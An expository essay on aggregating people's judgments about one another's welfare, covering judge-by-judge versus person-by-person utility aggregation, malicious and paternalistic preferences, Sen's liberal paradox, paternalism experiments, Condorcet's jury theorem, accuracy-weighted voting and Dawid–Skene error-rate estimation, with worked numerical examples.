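Even an observer who knows people's reasons has to decide whose preferences are mistaken. Segal and Zhou leave that decision to the members of society. Each member has a view of what everyone's utility should be, and society combines these views instead of the preferences people state. Some members may refuse to count a preference they regard as wrong. Others may agree that it is wrong but think society should accept it anyway. Segal and Zhou suppose that people may be willing to compromise on this.

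### Judge by judge or person by person

For each option, we can put these views in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each person. The entry uᵢⱼ is the utility that judge i thinks society should assign to person j. Society can combine the entries in two ways. It can go judge by judge, where each judge combines her own row into an overall evaluation of the option and society then combines these evaluations. Or it can go person by person, combining each column into one corrected utility for that person and then combining the corrected utilities across people.

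Suppose Ed and Fay share a flat and are thinking of moving to a village. Ed thinks he would flourish there but that Fay would be lonely, so he scores the move 4 for himself and 1 for her. Fay thinks the reverse. Both score staying at 2.2 for each of them.

They also have to choose how to combine the scores. One option is to multiply across people, which favours equality, since 2.5 × 2.5 is more than 4 × 1 although both pairs add to 5. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this rule the Nash product and restricts it to utilities of at least one. If Ed and Fay multiply across people and average across judges, the table for moving is as follows.

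| | Ed's utility | Fay's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed's view | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fay's view | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 or 6.25 |

Moving scores 4 (the average of the two products) if Ed and Fay combine the table judge by judge, and 6.25 (the product of the two averages) if they combine it person by person. Staying scores 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84 either way, so they should stay under the first method and move under the second.

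Each method overrides a unanimous verdict. The person-by-person method ranks moving above staying, although both judges think staying is better overall. The judge-by-judge method gives the opposite ranking, although both people have a higher corrected utility if they move. The judges' agreement is an example of spurious unanimity, because Ed wants to stay for Fay's sake and Fay wants to stay for Ed's.

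### Why the two methods agree only for sums

Segal and Zhou's theorem says that if both methods yield the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities:

W = the sum of fᵢⱼ(uᵢⱼ) over all judges i and all people j.

A short argument shows why for two judges and two people, provided the rule is smooth and a higher score always counts in an option's favour. Let a and b be Ed's scores for himself and for Fay, and c and d be Fay's scores for Ed and for herself. Let the exchange rate r(a, b) be the number of points of b that would make up for losing one point of a, when the changes are small.

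1. Judge by judge, society combines a and b before bringing in Fay's scores. The rate r(a, b) therefore depends only on a and b, and r(c, d) only on c and d.
2. Person by person, society combines a and c before bringing in the scores for Fay. The rate r(a, c) therefore depends only on a and c, and r(b, d) only on b and d.
3. Society can exchange a for d by way of b or by way of c, and the two routes must give the same rate, so r(a, b) × r(b, d) = r(a, c) × r(c, d).
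4. The left side doesn't contain c and the right side doesn't contain b, so neither affects the rate between a and d. If we hold b fixed, the left side is a factor that depends only on a, multiplied by a factor that depends only on d.
5. Dividing this rate by the others separates them in the same way. The value of an extra point therefore depends only on the score it is added to, and society ranks options by a sum A(a) + B(b) + C(c) + D(d).

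Multiplying across people and averaging across judges gives (ab + cd)/2, which violates the second step. The exchange rate between a and c is b/d, so the relative importance of Ed's and Fay's opinions about Ed depends on their opinions about Fay.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, trace the general result to a 1948 paper by Nataf and say it now follows easily from a 1968 theorem by Gorman. Their version requires continuity but not smoothness, and covers any table whose rows and columns both matter, such as one with states of the world as rows and dates as columns. It also allows a different function for each entry. If society treats all judges alike and all people alike, the same function f applies to every entry.

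Ed and Fay could therefore avoid the conflict by adding up all the scores. Moving then scores 10 and staying 8.8, whichever way they combine the table. They could also keep the product across people and replace the average across judges with a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Moving then scores 4 and staying 4.84, again either way. This rule also has the form the theorem requires, because ranking options by a product of scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms.

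These two solutions lead to opposite choices, and the theorem doesn't determine which function is right, so Ed and Fay still have to decide how much a low score should count. Adding the square roots of the scores gives 6 for moving and about 5.93 for staying, so even a modest extra concern for low scores makes the choice very close.

### What a sum cannot distinguish

Requiring the two methods to agree has a drawback. Suppose both judges had given Ed 4 and Fay 1. With one function f for every entry, the total would be 2f(4) + 2f(1), the same as in the original table. But in the original table the judges disagree about who would suffer, whereas now they agree that it would be Fay. An evaluator who dislikes inequality between people, but does not similarly object to disagreement between judges, might want to treat the two cases differently, and no sum of this kind allows that.

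Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the entries to interact while still combining the table in stages has to choose an order. They find the same choice in a debate about fairness under risk. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it is better than simply giving it to one of them, because the coin gives both an equal chance. John Broome argued that, among lotteries that give each person an equal chance of winning, one in which both win or both lose is better than one in which exactly one wins. Diamond combines each person's prospects first, while Broome evaluates each possible outcome first.

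Li and colleagues find Broome's criticism more convincing because only one of several mutually exclusive outcomes will occur, so the outcomes can't physically affect one another. This reasoning would favour combining the table judge by judge if exactly one of Ed and Fay is right. Whichever of them is right, the move would leave one with 4 and the other with 1, so neither would get their average of 2.5.

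But Ed and Fay might each be making a rough guess about the same two lives, with independent errors. In that case 2.5 may be a reasonable estimate for both people, and it makes sense to settle each person's utility first. The better order therefore depends on why the judges disagree, and we can't tell that from the scores alone.

### When judges defer

If every judge defers to the person concerned, each judge enters everyone's own utility uⱼ, so all the rows are the same. The sum is then the number of judges multiplied by the sum of f(uⱼ) over all the people. The number of judges doesn't affect the ranking, so only people's own utilities matter, as consumer sovereignty requires. If Ed and Fay defer to each other, moving gives both of them 4 and wins easily. If they correct each other instead and multiply the scores, neither recommends moving, even though each wants it for themselves.

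When judges don't defer, both the number and the size of their scores matter. Mira's choice between two drugs affects only her, so her table has a single column, shown here as a row. The informed Mira disagrees with her doctor and sister only about the value of a drowsy hour, while the misinformed Mira disagrees with them only about whether drug A harms the liver.

| | Mira | Doctor | Sister | Total |
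|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Mira, drug A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Informed Mira, drug B | 9.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 32.4 |
| Misinformed Mira, drug A | 12 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Misinformed Mira, drug B | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |

If we add up everyone's scores, Mira's preferred option loses when she is informed and wins when she is misinformed. This seems backwards, because the case for correcting her is strongest when she is wrong about the facts. Her option wins when she is misinformed because her false belief makes a large difference to her scores, while the truth makes only a small difference to the others' scores. Multiplying the scores gives the same results.

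An evaluator can avoid the second result by correcting factual errors before anyone fills in the table. If Mira learned about the liver damage, she would score A at 10 like the others, and B would win. The first result is harder to avoid because it remains even if Mira is informed and her sister defers to her. B's total falls to 9.6 + 11.4 + 9.6 = 30.6, which is still above A's 30 because the doctor's strong opinion outweighs Mira's and her sister's weak ones.

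One response is to limit the corrections that judges may make. In *The economic uses of utilitarianism*, James Mirrlees accepts that people can be wrong about their own well-being, for instance by giving too little weight to future experiences, but he requires any correction to have an empirical basis. The doctor's claim about the liver clearly has one, but the value he places on a drowsy hour may not.

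### Malicious preferences

People also regard some preferences as wrong because they harm others. Suppose a promotion would raise Ivy's utility from 5 to 8. Her colleague Gus has a utility of 6 if she doesn't get it. The promotion wouldn't affect his work or pay, but he resents her and reports a utility of 2 if she gets it. The reported utilities add up to 10 with the promotion and 11 without it. If society ignores the resentment and counts Gus at 6 either way, the totals are 14 and 11, and Ivy should get the promotion.

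John Harsanyi, who derived the weighted sum of utilities, thought society should ignore such preferences. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from social utility, even when they reflected what a person truly wanted. He reasoned that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Gus doesn't require anyone to help him hurt Ivy.

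This exclusion differs from correcting Mira's belief about the liver, because Gus may be right that Ivy's success would make him miserable. If he is, and welfare is the quality of experience, a score of 6 overstates how well his life would go. The corrected score then reflects a moral view about which of his losses should count. An evaluator who later reads the table as estimates of welfare will misread that entry.

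Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences also leaves open who identifies them. A neighbour who objects to a loud party may be envious, or may just want to sleep. Segal and Zhou's approach lets judges disagree about such cases. But Gus is also a judge, so he can express his resentment in the scores he gives Ivy.

Suppose Gus, Ivy and a third colleague all act as judges. Ivy and the colleague each score the promotion 6 for Gus and 8 for Ivy. Gus scores it 2 for himself but admits that it would be worth 8 to her. The promotion's total is 14 + 14 + 10 = 38, compared with 33 without it. If Gus instead claims that the new job would make Ivy miserable and scores it 1 for her, the total falls to 31 and the promotion loses. Excluding malice from people's preferences therefore isn't enough if malicious people can also correct the preferences of others.

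### Meddling and the liberal paradox

Judges who mean well can do similar damage. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a small amount of individual liberty. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

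Suppose each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude would choose nobody reading it, so the rule must rank that above Prude reading it. Lewd would choose to read it, so the rule must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks those options in that order. The three rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that any rule that obeys the Pareto principle and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options will produce such a conflict for some set of preferences.

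Correcting the preferences can remove the conflict. Suppose both men agree to count only how each man's own reading affects him. Prude then gets a utility of 1 if he doesn't read the book, Lewd gets 1 if he reads it himself, and each gets 0 otherwise. The total is 2 if Lewd reads it, 1 if nobody does and 0 if Prude does. This ranking respects both men's rights. It overrides their unanimous preference for Prude to read the book rather than Lewd, but that preference came from each man's interest in what the other read.

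Each man now also judges what would be good for the other. Prude thinks the book would corrupt Lewd, so he gives Lewd a score of −3 if Lewd reads it and 0 otherwise. Lewd thinks the book would liberate Prude, so he gives Prude a score of 3 if Prude reads it and 0 otherwise. Each still scores himself as before.

| | Prude's scores, added up | Lewd's scores, added up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads it | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |
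| Nobody reads it | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Prude reads it | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

The ranking is now reversed, and it violates both men's rights. Each man has sincerely said what he thinks is good for the other, as the method requires. Neither has counted any of his own interests twice or wished the other harm.

Sen later suggested that a person might respect others' rights by not wanting all of his own preferences to count. Prude could think that Lewd should not read the book and still enter Lewd's own score in the table, because Lewd should decide how to spend his own evening. Some of the members in Segal and Zhou take the same position when they think a preference is wrong but want society to accept it. This protects Lewd only if enough of the judges take that position.

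### Outvoted about one's own good

A minority is especially vulnerable when judges correct one another. Suppose one of the ten residents of a care home keeps a month-long religious fast. For herself, she scores being free to fast at 8 and having to eat at 4. The other nine think fasting is unhealthy, and each scores the two options at 5 and 6 for her. Nobody else's life changes either way. When the scores are added, the freedom to fast gets 8 + 9 × 5 = 53 and the rule against it gets 4 + 9 × 6 = 58, so the rule is chosen despite her preference.

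Consumer sovereignty would let her fast, because she gains and nobody loses. Here the others outvote her, though they have nothing at stake and only mild opinions. If three of the ten residents fasted and agreed about what was good for one another, each would get 59 for fasting and 54 for eating, so they would be free to fast. This method therefore protects someone better when more people share her way of life.

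Giving the person's own score extra weight would help. The two methods can still agree, because the general theorem allows a different function for each entry. With ten residents, the woman is free to fast if her score counts more than 2.25 times as much as anyone else's. With 1,000 residents, it would have to count about 250 times as much. A fixed share of the total weight works better. If her score has more than a fifth of the weight and the other judges divide the rest, she is free to fast however many judges there are. If every person has all the weight in her own column, the result is consumer sovereignty.

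The theorem doesn't determine the share. It could depend on how well she knows her own situation and on the value people place on making their own choices. Harsanyi (1982), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, adds a procedural utility V for free choice. He uses it to argue that morality need not demand the best possible action. An action with outcome utility W″ is also permissible if W″ + V is at least as great as the best available utility W′. In the case of the informed Mira, the average scores are 10 for A and 10.8 for B. If we extend Harsanyi's idea to this case, letting her have A is permissible if choosing for herself is worth at least 0.8.

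A stricter safeguard is to act on the judges' views only when they all agree. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reaches such a rule from a question in metaethics. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what a group of idealized advisors, fully informed and impartial, would prefer. If those advisors still disagreed, these philosophers would need a way to combine their moral rankings. Segal and Zhou's method raises a similar problem once each judge has evaluated an option for everyone.

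Adler lets the rankings be incomplete and assumes that the advisors might hold any combination of them. He requires the combined ranking to follow two versions of the Pareto principle, to treat all advisors alike, and to compare two options using only the advisors' preferences between those two. With three or more options, just one rule satisfies these conditions. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if every advisor does.

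Under this rule, the two options remain unranked, because the woman can block the nine residents' judgment that she should stop fasting, and they can block her judgment that she should be free to fast. Adler's requirement to treat all advisors alike suits a question on which nobody has special standing. It is hard to justify in the care home, because one of the ten judges is the woman who will go without food or have to eat.

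Adler also considers assuming less disagreement, which allows rules such as majority vote. But if the ranking must depend only on the advisors' orderings in every situation, and must also meet one mild condition, the result is again unanimity. A sum of scores avoids this result because it also uses the strength of each opinion. The doctor's strong opinion can then outweigh two weak ones, so the judges' scores must be comparable.

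Adler adds that preferences must be self-interested to indicate a person's well-being, but impartial to count as moral views. In the table, this means that a judge such as Ed or Fay should score each person's life from that person's point of view and be impartial only when combining the scores, which is hard to do.

### How people correct strangers in an experiment

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, tested how people act when they can restrict a stranger's choices. In 2018 they recruited 303 participants in Cologne as "Choice Architects", who decided which options later participants, the "Choosers", would have. Each menu had three options, each combining a payment that day with one six months later. Taking more now always meant receiving less in total. In one menu, for example, the options were nothing now and €15 later, €3 now and €10 later, and €5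 now and €1 later.

The Choice Architects had to leave at least one option available, and their pay didn't depend on what they removed. They could send the Chooser a message or advise against an option without removing it, so those who only wanted to give advice didn't need to restrict anything. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option they had ranked highest. Removing an option therefore couldn't spare Choosers the effort of resisting it.

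Choice Architects removed the least patient option in 32.7 per cent of decisions, the middle option in 11.6 per cent and the most patient option in 5.1 per cent. About 45 per cent of Choice Architects imposed a minimum level of patience, so whenever they removed an option, they also removed every less patient one. Another 38 per cent removed nothing. Each extra euro that a Chooser would lose by taking an option made Choice Architects 2.9 percentage points more likely to remove it.

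People who removed options from the Chooser's menu mostly thought they were helping. When Ambuehl and colleagues asked participants to compare the full menu with the set they had left available, 29.6 per cent of answers rated their own set as better for the Chooser and 10.5 per cent as worse. Most of the remaining answers presumably came from people who had removed nothing. When the researchers chose the restriction, using a different menu, 34.5 per cent of answers rated the smaller set as better and 54.8 per cent as worse.

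The Choice Architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, rather than only wanting to protect people from the temptation of immediate money. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed both payments by a week, so that no option paid anything immediately, Choice Architects imposed slightly more patience. By Bernheim's own standard, their case for removing options was weak, since an informed person can give little weight to the future without having misunderstood anything.

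Several days before the laboratory session, the Choice Architects had chosen between earlier and later payments for themselves. Those who had chosen more patiently imposed more patience on others. If the Choice Architects had been trying to save others from the weaknesses they had themselves, the less patient ones would have done so. Ambuehl and colleagues call the behaviour they observed "ideals-projective paternalism", because people act as if their own ideals also apply to others. They found a similar pattern in attitudes to real policies. For example, people who drank less were more supportive of higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

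Choice Architects also wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they themselves would. As a result, patient and impatient Choice Architects expected their restrictions to affect Choosers about equally often, although the patient ones imposed stricter limits. Some of them therefore interfered more than they realized.

If judges fill in Segal and Zhou's table in this way, each column will partly reflect the judges' own tastes. In a group of eight patient people and two impatient ones, most of the scores for the impatient pair would come from people who disapprove of impatience. The average would look like a consensus about what is good for the pair, even if none of the eight knew anything about the pair's circumstances.

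The Choice Architects did consider other people's views, however, and imposed much more patience on Choosers who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content with their impatience. This is a reason to tell judges what a person thinks of her own preferences before they score her options. The experiment involved small sums and strangers. Mira's sister knows her well, so she may project less, but she may also feel more entitled to interfere.

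### How people combine other people's rankings

A second experiment, reported in *Interpreting the Will of the People* (2021), gave participants no opportunity to correct anyone. Ambuehl and Bernheim showed them the rankings of five other people and asked them to choose for the group. In some decisions they distributed five work tasks among the five people, and in others they directed a donation to a Swiss political party. The participants had nothing to gain from their choices, and they knew that any decision might apply to a real group. The researchers compared each participant's choices with those that various voting rules would produce.

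To see how such rules differ, suppose three of the five people rank X first, Y second and Z third, while the other two rank Y first, Z second and X third. X would win a majority vote against either alternative. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins. Two people rank X last, and nobody ranks Y last.

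Few participants acted like majoritarians. The large majority chose as if they gave points for each rank, and the Borda count was one of the two most common patterns. More than 60 per cent used a rule that favours compromise more strongly than the Borda count does, because moving someone up from last place matters more than moving them up to first. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 0.8 and a last place nothing. If four people rank X, Y, Z in that order and a fifth ranks them Y, Z, X, then X gets 4 points and Y gets 4.2. Y wins because the fifth person's strong objection to X outweighs the others' preference for it. The Borda count would have chosen X by 8 points to 6.

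Ambuehl and Bernheim found evidence that participants were guessing how strongly people felt. Participants generally kept their choice when an option they had not chosen became unavailable but stayed in the rankings, but they often changed it when that option was also removed from the rankings. In the first example, deleting Z from the rankings hides that two people put X below even Z. The rankings then show only that three people prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X.

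Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden combined rankings in much the same way when directing donations to charities. This suggests that many people would support a rule for combining interests that gives extra weight to whoever does worst, such as adding logarithms instead of taking a simple sum. Such a rule might help the woman who fasts, provided the others accept her own ranking of the two options. But the nine residents in the example didn't accept it, and the rule can work against her if the judges believe that fasting harms her.

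The participants also knew that each ranking showed what one person wanted. They might have been less willing to compromise if the rankings had been five doctors' opinions about one patient, because the patient needs to know which doctors are right.

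## When agreement among judges is evidence

If five doctors disagree about which of two drugs will help a patient, she needs to know how likely each doctor is to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used probability theory to work out when the majority of a group of judges can be trusted.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a choice between two options. It assumes that one option is the right answer for everybody, and that each judge chooses it with the same probability p, which is above one half. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the larger an odd-numbered group of judges is, the more likely its majority is to be right, and this probability approaches one as the group grows.

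Suppose three judges each have an accuracy of 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Suppose 101 judges choose between two options, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because the share of right votes in a group that large is usually close to 60 per cent, well above half.

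If each judge's accuracy is 0.4 instead, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352 for three judges and about 0.02 for 101. Intelligent people can easily be this inaccurate on a particular question, for instance if they have all seen a misleading advertisement.

### What a unanimous verdict shows

An evaluator who has seen the votes wants to know how likely the winning answer is to be right. Suppose drugs A and B are equally likely to be better for Mira, and three independent judges, each right with probability 0.6, all choose B. The probability that all three choose B is 0.216 if B is better and 0.064 if A is better. Given their votes, the probability that B is better is therefore 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77.

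Each vote for B multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so three votes make the odds 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, which gives the same figure. If the judges split two to one, one vote on each side cancels out, and the probability that the majority is right is 0.6, the same as for a single judge. A vote of 51 to 49 is no stronger evidence than a vote of two to nil. Earlier evidence also matters. If previous trials had made B 10 per cent likely to be better, three votes for it would raise the probability to 27 per cent.

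If two of the judges copy the third, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability that they are right stays at 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model with one opinion leader, whom each of the other judges copies with some probability. The results for three judges of accuracy 0.6 are as follows.

| Chance that each follower copies the leader | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
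|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 77% |
| 50% | 58% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

When judges copy one another, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If moderately accurate judges nearly always agree, an evaluator should suspect that they are not independent.

### Errors with a common cause

Judges can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other and vote by secret ballot, because the same things can influence them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such influences, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as heat or noise.

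Suppose a group of doctors all read the same report of a drug trial. Three quarters of such reports are sound, and a doctor who reads a sound one is right with probability 0.7. The rest are misleading, and a doctor who reads a misleading one is right with probability 0.3. Each doctor's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, as before. If the doctors interpret the report independently, a majority of three is right 64.2 per cent of the time, almost as often as with fully independent errors. But however many doctors join the group, the figure never exceeds 75 per cent, because a misleading report misleads most of them. If ten readers of the same report all agreed, they would be right with probability 0.75, compared with 0.98 for ten fully independent judges of accuracy 0.6 who all agreed.

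The example also shows why Condorcet's assumptions are rarely all true at once. Across all reports, the doctors are right more often than wrong, but their errors are correlated. Their errors are independent if we consider only cases with a misleading report, but in those cases the doctors are usually wrong. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. If judges face favourable circumstances at least as often as equally unfavourable ones, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability usually has a limit below certainty.

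Discussion makes judges less independent, because they share their sources, but it often makes each of them more accurate. Suppose a discussion raises three doctors' accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 but leads them all to the same answer. The group is then right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for a majority vote if they had judged independently. The discussion improves the group's answer, but an outsider should count that answer as one vote rather than three.

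### Weighting judges by accuracy

When judges differ in accuracy, they should not have equal votes. Let pᵢ be judge i's accuracy. If B is the right answer, a judge votes for B with probability pᵢ, and if A is right, the same judge votes for B with probability 1 − pᵢ. A vote for B therefore multiplies the odds that B is right by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for A divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote should have the weight

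wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

If A and B were equally likely to be right before the vote, the option with the greater total weight is more likely to be right. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Mulligan credits this result to two papers from the early 1980s, one by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush and the other by Bernard Grofman, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld.

The opinion of a judge of accuracy 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9. Five judges of accuracy 0.6 who agree multiply them by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and six by 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4. The more accurate judge therefore outweighs five of the others but not six, and is right with probability 0.54 when five disagree and 0.44 when six do. A judge of accuracy 0.5 has a weight of zero, and a judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because that judge's opinion is evidence for the opposite answer.

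In Mulligan's example, two junior doctors, each with an accuracy of 0.7, and a specialist with an accuracy of 0.85 have to choose a treatment. The specialist's judgment outweighs the other two combined, so the group should follow the specialist. Mulligan thinks the junior doctors would have no legitimate complaint, since everyone's aim is to save the patient.

But ignoring the two junior doctors gains very little. The specialist alone is right 85 per cent of the time, and a simple majority of the three would be right 84.7 per cent of the time. If the specialist were right 84 per cent of the time, the two junior doctors together would outweigh the specialist. Ignoring them is therefore worthwhile only if someone has measured all three accuracies very precisely.

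Some judges are better at recognizing one answer than the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, mention a physician who relies on a test that finds a disease too often. Suppose she identifies 90 per cent of ill patients but also calls 60 per cent of healthy ones ill. When she says that a patient is ill, the odds of illness rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. When she says that a patient is healthy, they fall by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that a weighted vote is still best, and that her weight should be the logarithm of 1.5 × 4 = 6. The weight one side needs to win then depends on how common the disease is and how harmful each kind of error would be.

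An evaluator may know which judges are more accurate without knowing by how much. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues compare rules for this case in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*. One rule counts the judgments in order, starting with the most accurate judge, and selects the answer that has the largest lead at any point. Suppose the best two of five judges choose A and the other three choose B. A leads by two after the second judge, and B never leads by more than one, so the rule selects A. This rule limits how much more likely the rejected answer could be than the chosen one. A second rule selects the answer whose likelihood is higher in the worst case. It follows the majority and selects B. Both rules are reasonable, so a ranking of the judges doesn't always determine whom to believe.

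### Majority and unanimity

Suppose three doctors, each right 60% of the time, must decide whether to switch Mira from drug A to drug B. They could require a majority or a unanimous vote.

| | Switch her when B is better | Switch her when A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| Unanimity | 21.6% | 6.4% |

A unanimity rule prevents most harmful switches, but also most helpful ones. Baharad, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2018), in *Variable Competence and Collective Performance*, give the general formulas. If the option that needs every vote is right, n judges choose it with probability pⁿ. If the other option is right, they choose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example, these probabilities are 0.216 and 0.936. If the two cases are equally common, the doctors are right 57.6 per cent of the time, less often than any one of them alone.

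Unanimity can still be the better rule if a harmful switch is sufficiently worse than a missed opportunity. Suppose it is c times as bad, and each drug is equally likely to be better. Then majority rule is best when c is below 1.5, and unanimity is best when c is between 1.5 and 3.375. Above 3.375, the doctors should leave Mira on A even if they all recommend B. These thresholds are the odds that B is better after a two-to-one vote for B and after a unanimous one. Acting only on unanimous corrections therefore makes sense when wrongly correcting someone is moderately worse than failing to correct her.

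The unanimity rule becomes less useful as the group grows. Ten independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would all recommend the better drug only 0.6 per cent of the time. The rule is also sensitive to careless judges. If a fourth judge who tosses a coin joins the three doctors, its success rate falls from 57.6 to 53.8 per cent. Baharad and colleagues show that adding such a judge can do more harm than losing a competent one. By contrast, under majority rule, adding two coin-tossers reduces the three doctors' success rate from 64.8 to 61.2 per cent, while removing two of the doctors reduces it to 60.

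### Estimating a true ranking

With three or more options, the judges may be trying to discover a whole ranking. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) explains that Condorcet proposed a rule for finding the most likely ranking. The rule assumes that a true ranking exists and that each judge compares each pair of options correctly with the same probability, which is above one half. The most likely ranking is then the one that matches the most comparisons made by the judges.

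Suppose three doctors rank treatment X first, Y second and Z third, and two others rank Y first, Z second and X third. Each doctor compares three pairs, so there are 15 comparisons. The ranking X, Y, Z matches 11 of them. The ranking Y, X, Z matches 10, and Y, Z, X matches 9. The other three match 6 or fewer, so the most likely ranking is X, Y, Z.

Condorcet also thought that an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be the best. Young points out that this isn't always true, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. In the example of the five doctors, X beats each of the other treatments, but the Borda count selects Y. The probability that Y is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put Y first. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote and p is 0.55, Y is best with probability 0.44 and X with probability 0.40.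 If p is 0.6, X is very slightly more likely to be best.

When judges are only a little better than chance, a unanimous comparison between Y and Z is also useful evidence about Y. As the judges become more accurate, the direct comparison between X and Y becomes more decisive. The best rule for estimating the right answer therefore depends on how accurate the judges are.

The method also works when majorities form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If there is a true ranking, at least one of these majorities must be wrong. With three options, the most likely ranking reverses the narrowest majority.

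### Estimating accuracy without the answers

An evaluator can weight judges by accuracy without a set of questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. Researchers now also use the method for people who label text.

1. Start with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's.
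2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing the judge's answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use those error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is for each patient.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

The full model estimates how often each judge mistakes each condition for each other one, but a simpler version with one accuracy per judge shows how it works. Suppose Hugo, Jan and Kim diagnose 100 patients, half of whom are ill. Hugo's accuracy is 90 per cent, Jan's and Kim's are 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. On average, all three give the same diagnosis for 45 patients. Hugo disagrees with the other two on 13 patients, Jan on 21 and Kim on 21.

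An evaluator sees only these disagreements. Hugo agrees with the majority about 87 patients, and Jan and Kim each do so about 79. If we treat 87 and 79 per cent as their accuracies, Hugo has a 32 per cent chance of being right when he disagrees with both colleagues. Weighting each diagnosis by its probability gives new estimates of about 85 per cent for Hugo and 74 per cent for the others. After many more rounds of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure, the estimates reach the true figures of 90 and 70 per cent. Hugo then has a 62 per cent chance of being right about each of the 13 patients on whom his colleagues outvoted him.

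Hugo agrees with each colleague about 66 patients, while they agree with each other about only 58. This suggests that he is probably the most accurate of the three, because independent judges who are often right agree with one another more than judges who are often wrong. But accuracies of 10, 30 and 30 per cent would produce the same pattern of agreement, with all the diagnoses reversed. Anyone who starts from the majority's answers is assuming that the judges are mostly better than chance.

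The method also assumes that the judges err independently once we know a patient's true condition. Suppose Jan and Kim learned the same faulty way of reading a scan and always give the same diagnosis. Each is still right on 70 of the 100 patients, and Hugo on 90. Jan and Kim outvote him on 34 patients, and he is right on 27 of those. An evaluator who starts from the majority's answers estimates that Jan and Kim are always right and that Hugo is right 66 per cent of the time. Hugo's disagreements with them then get no weight, so the estimates never change. The evaluator ranks the best doctor last, and seeing more patients wouldn't correct this.

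*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) examines models of this kind, with applications to juries, surveys and diagnoses. An independent check, such as a biopsy, on some of the 34 disputed patients would reveal Jan and Kim's mistake. If Hugo had learned the same faulty method, all three doctors would have agreed on those patients. To find the mistake, the evaluator would then have to check patients whose diagnoses nobody disputed, where a check seems least necessary.

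### Is there a right answer about what is good for someone?

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. Whether drug A damages the liver clearly has an objectively correct answer. It is less clear whether q does, the worth of a drowsy hour compared with an alert one, on which the informed Mira disagrees with her doctor and sister.

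Each main theory of welfare gives a different answer. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed desires, the right value of q is the one an informed Mira would accept. Mira can presumably guess this value better than her doctor and sister can. If they each have an accuracy of 0.6, an accuracy of 0.7 is enough for her to outweigh both, since 0.7/0.3 is greater than (0.6/0.4)². If welfare is the quality of experience, the most accurate judges may be patients who have already taken B. If a long life is good for people whether or not they want it, an evaluator can't measure how often the doctor and the sister are right about q without already knowing how good a long life is.

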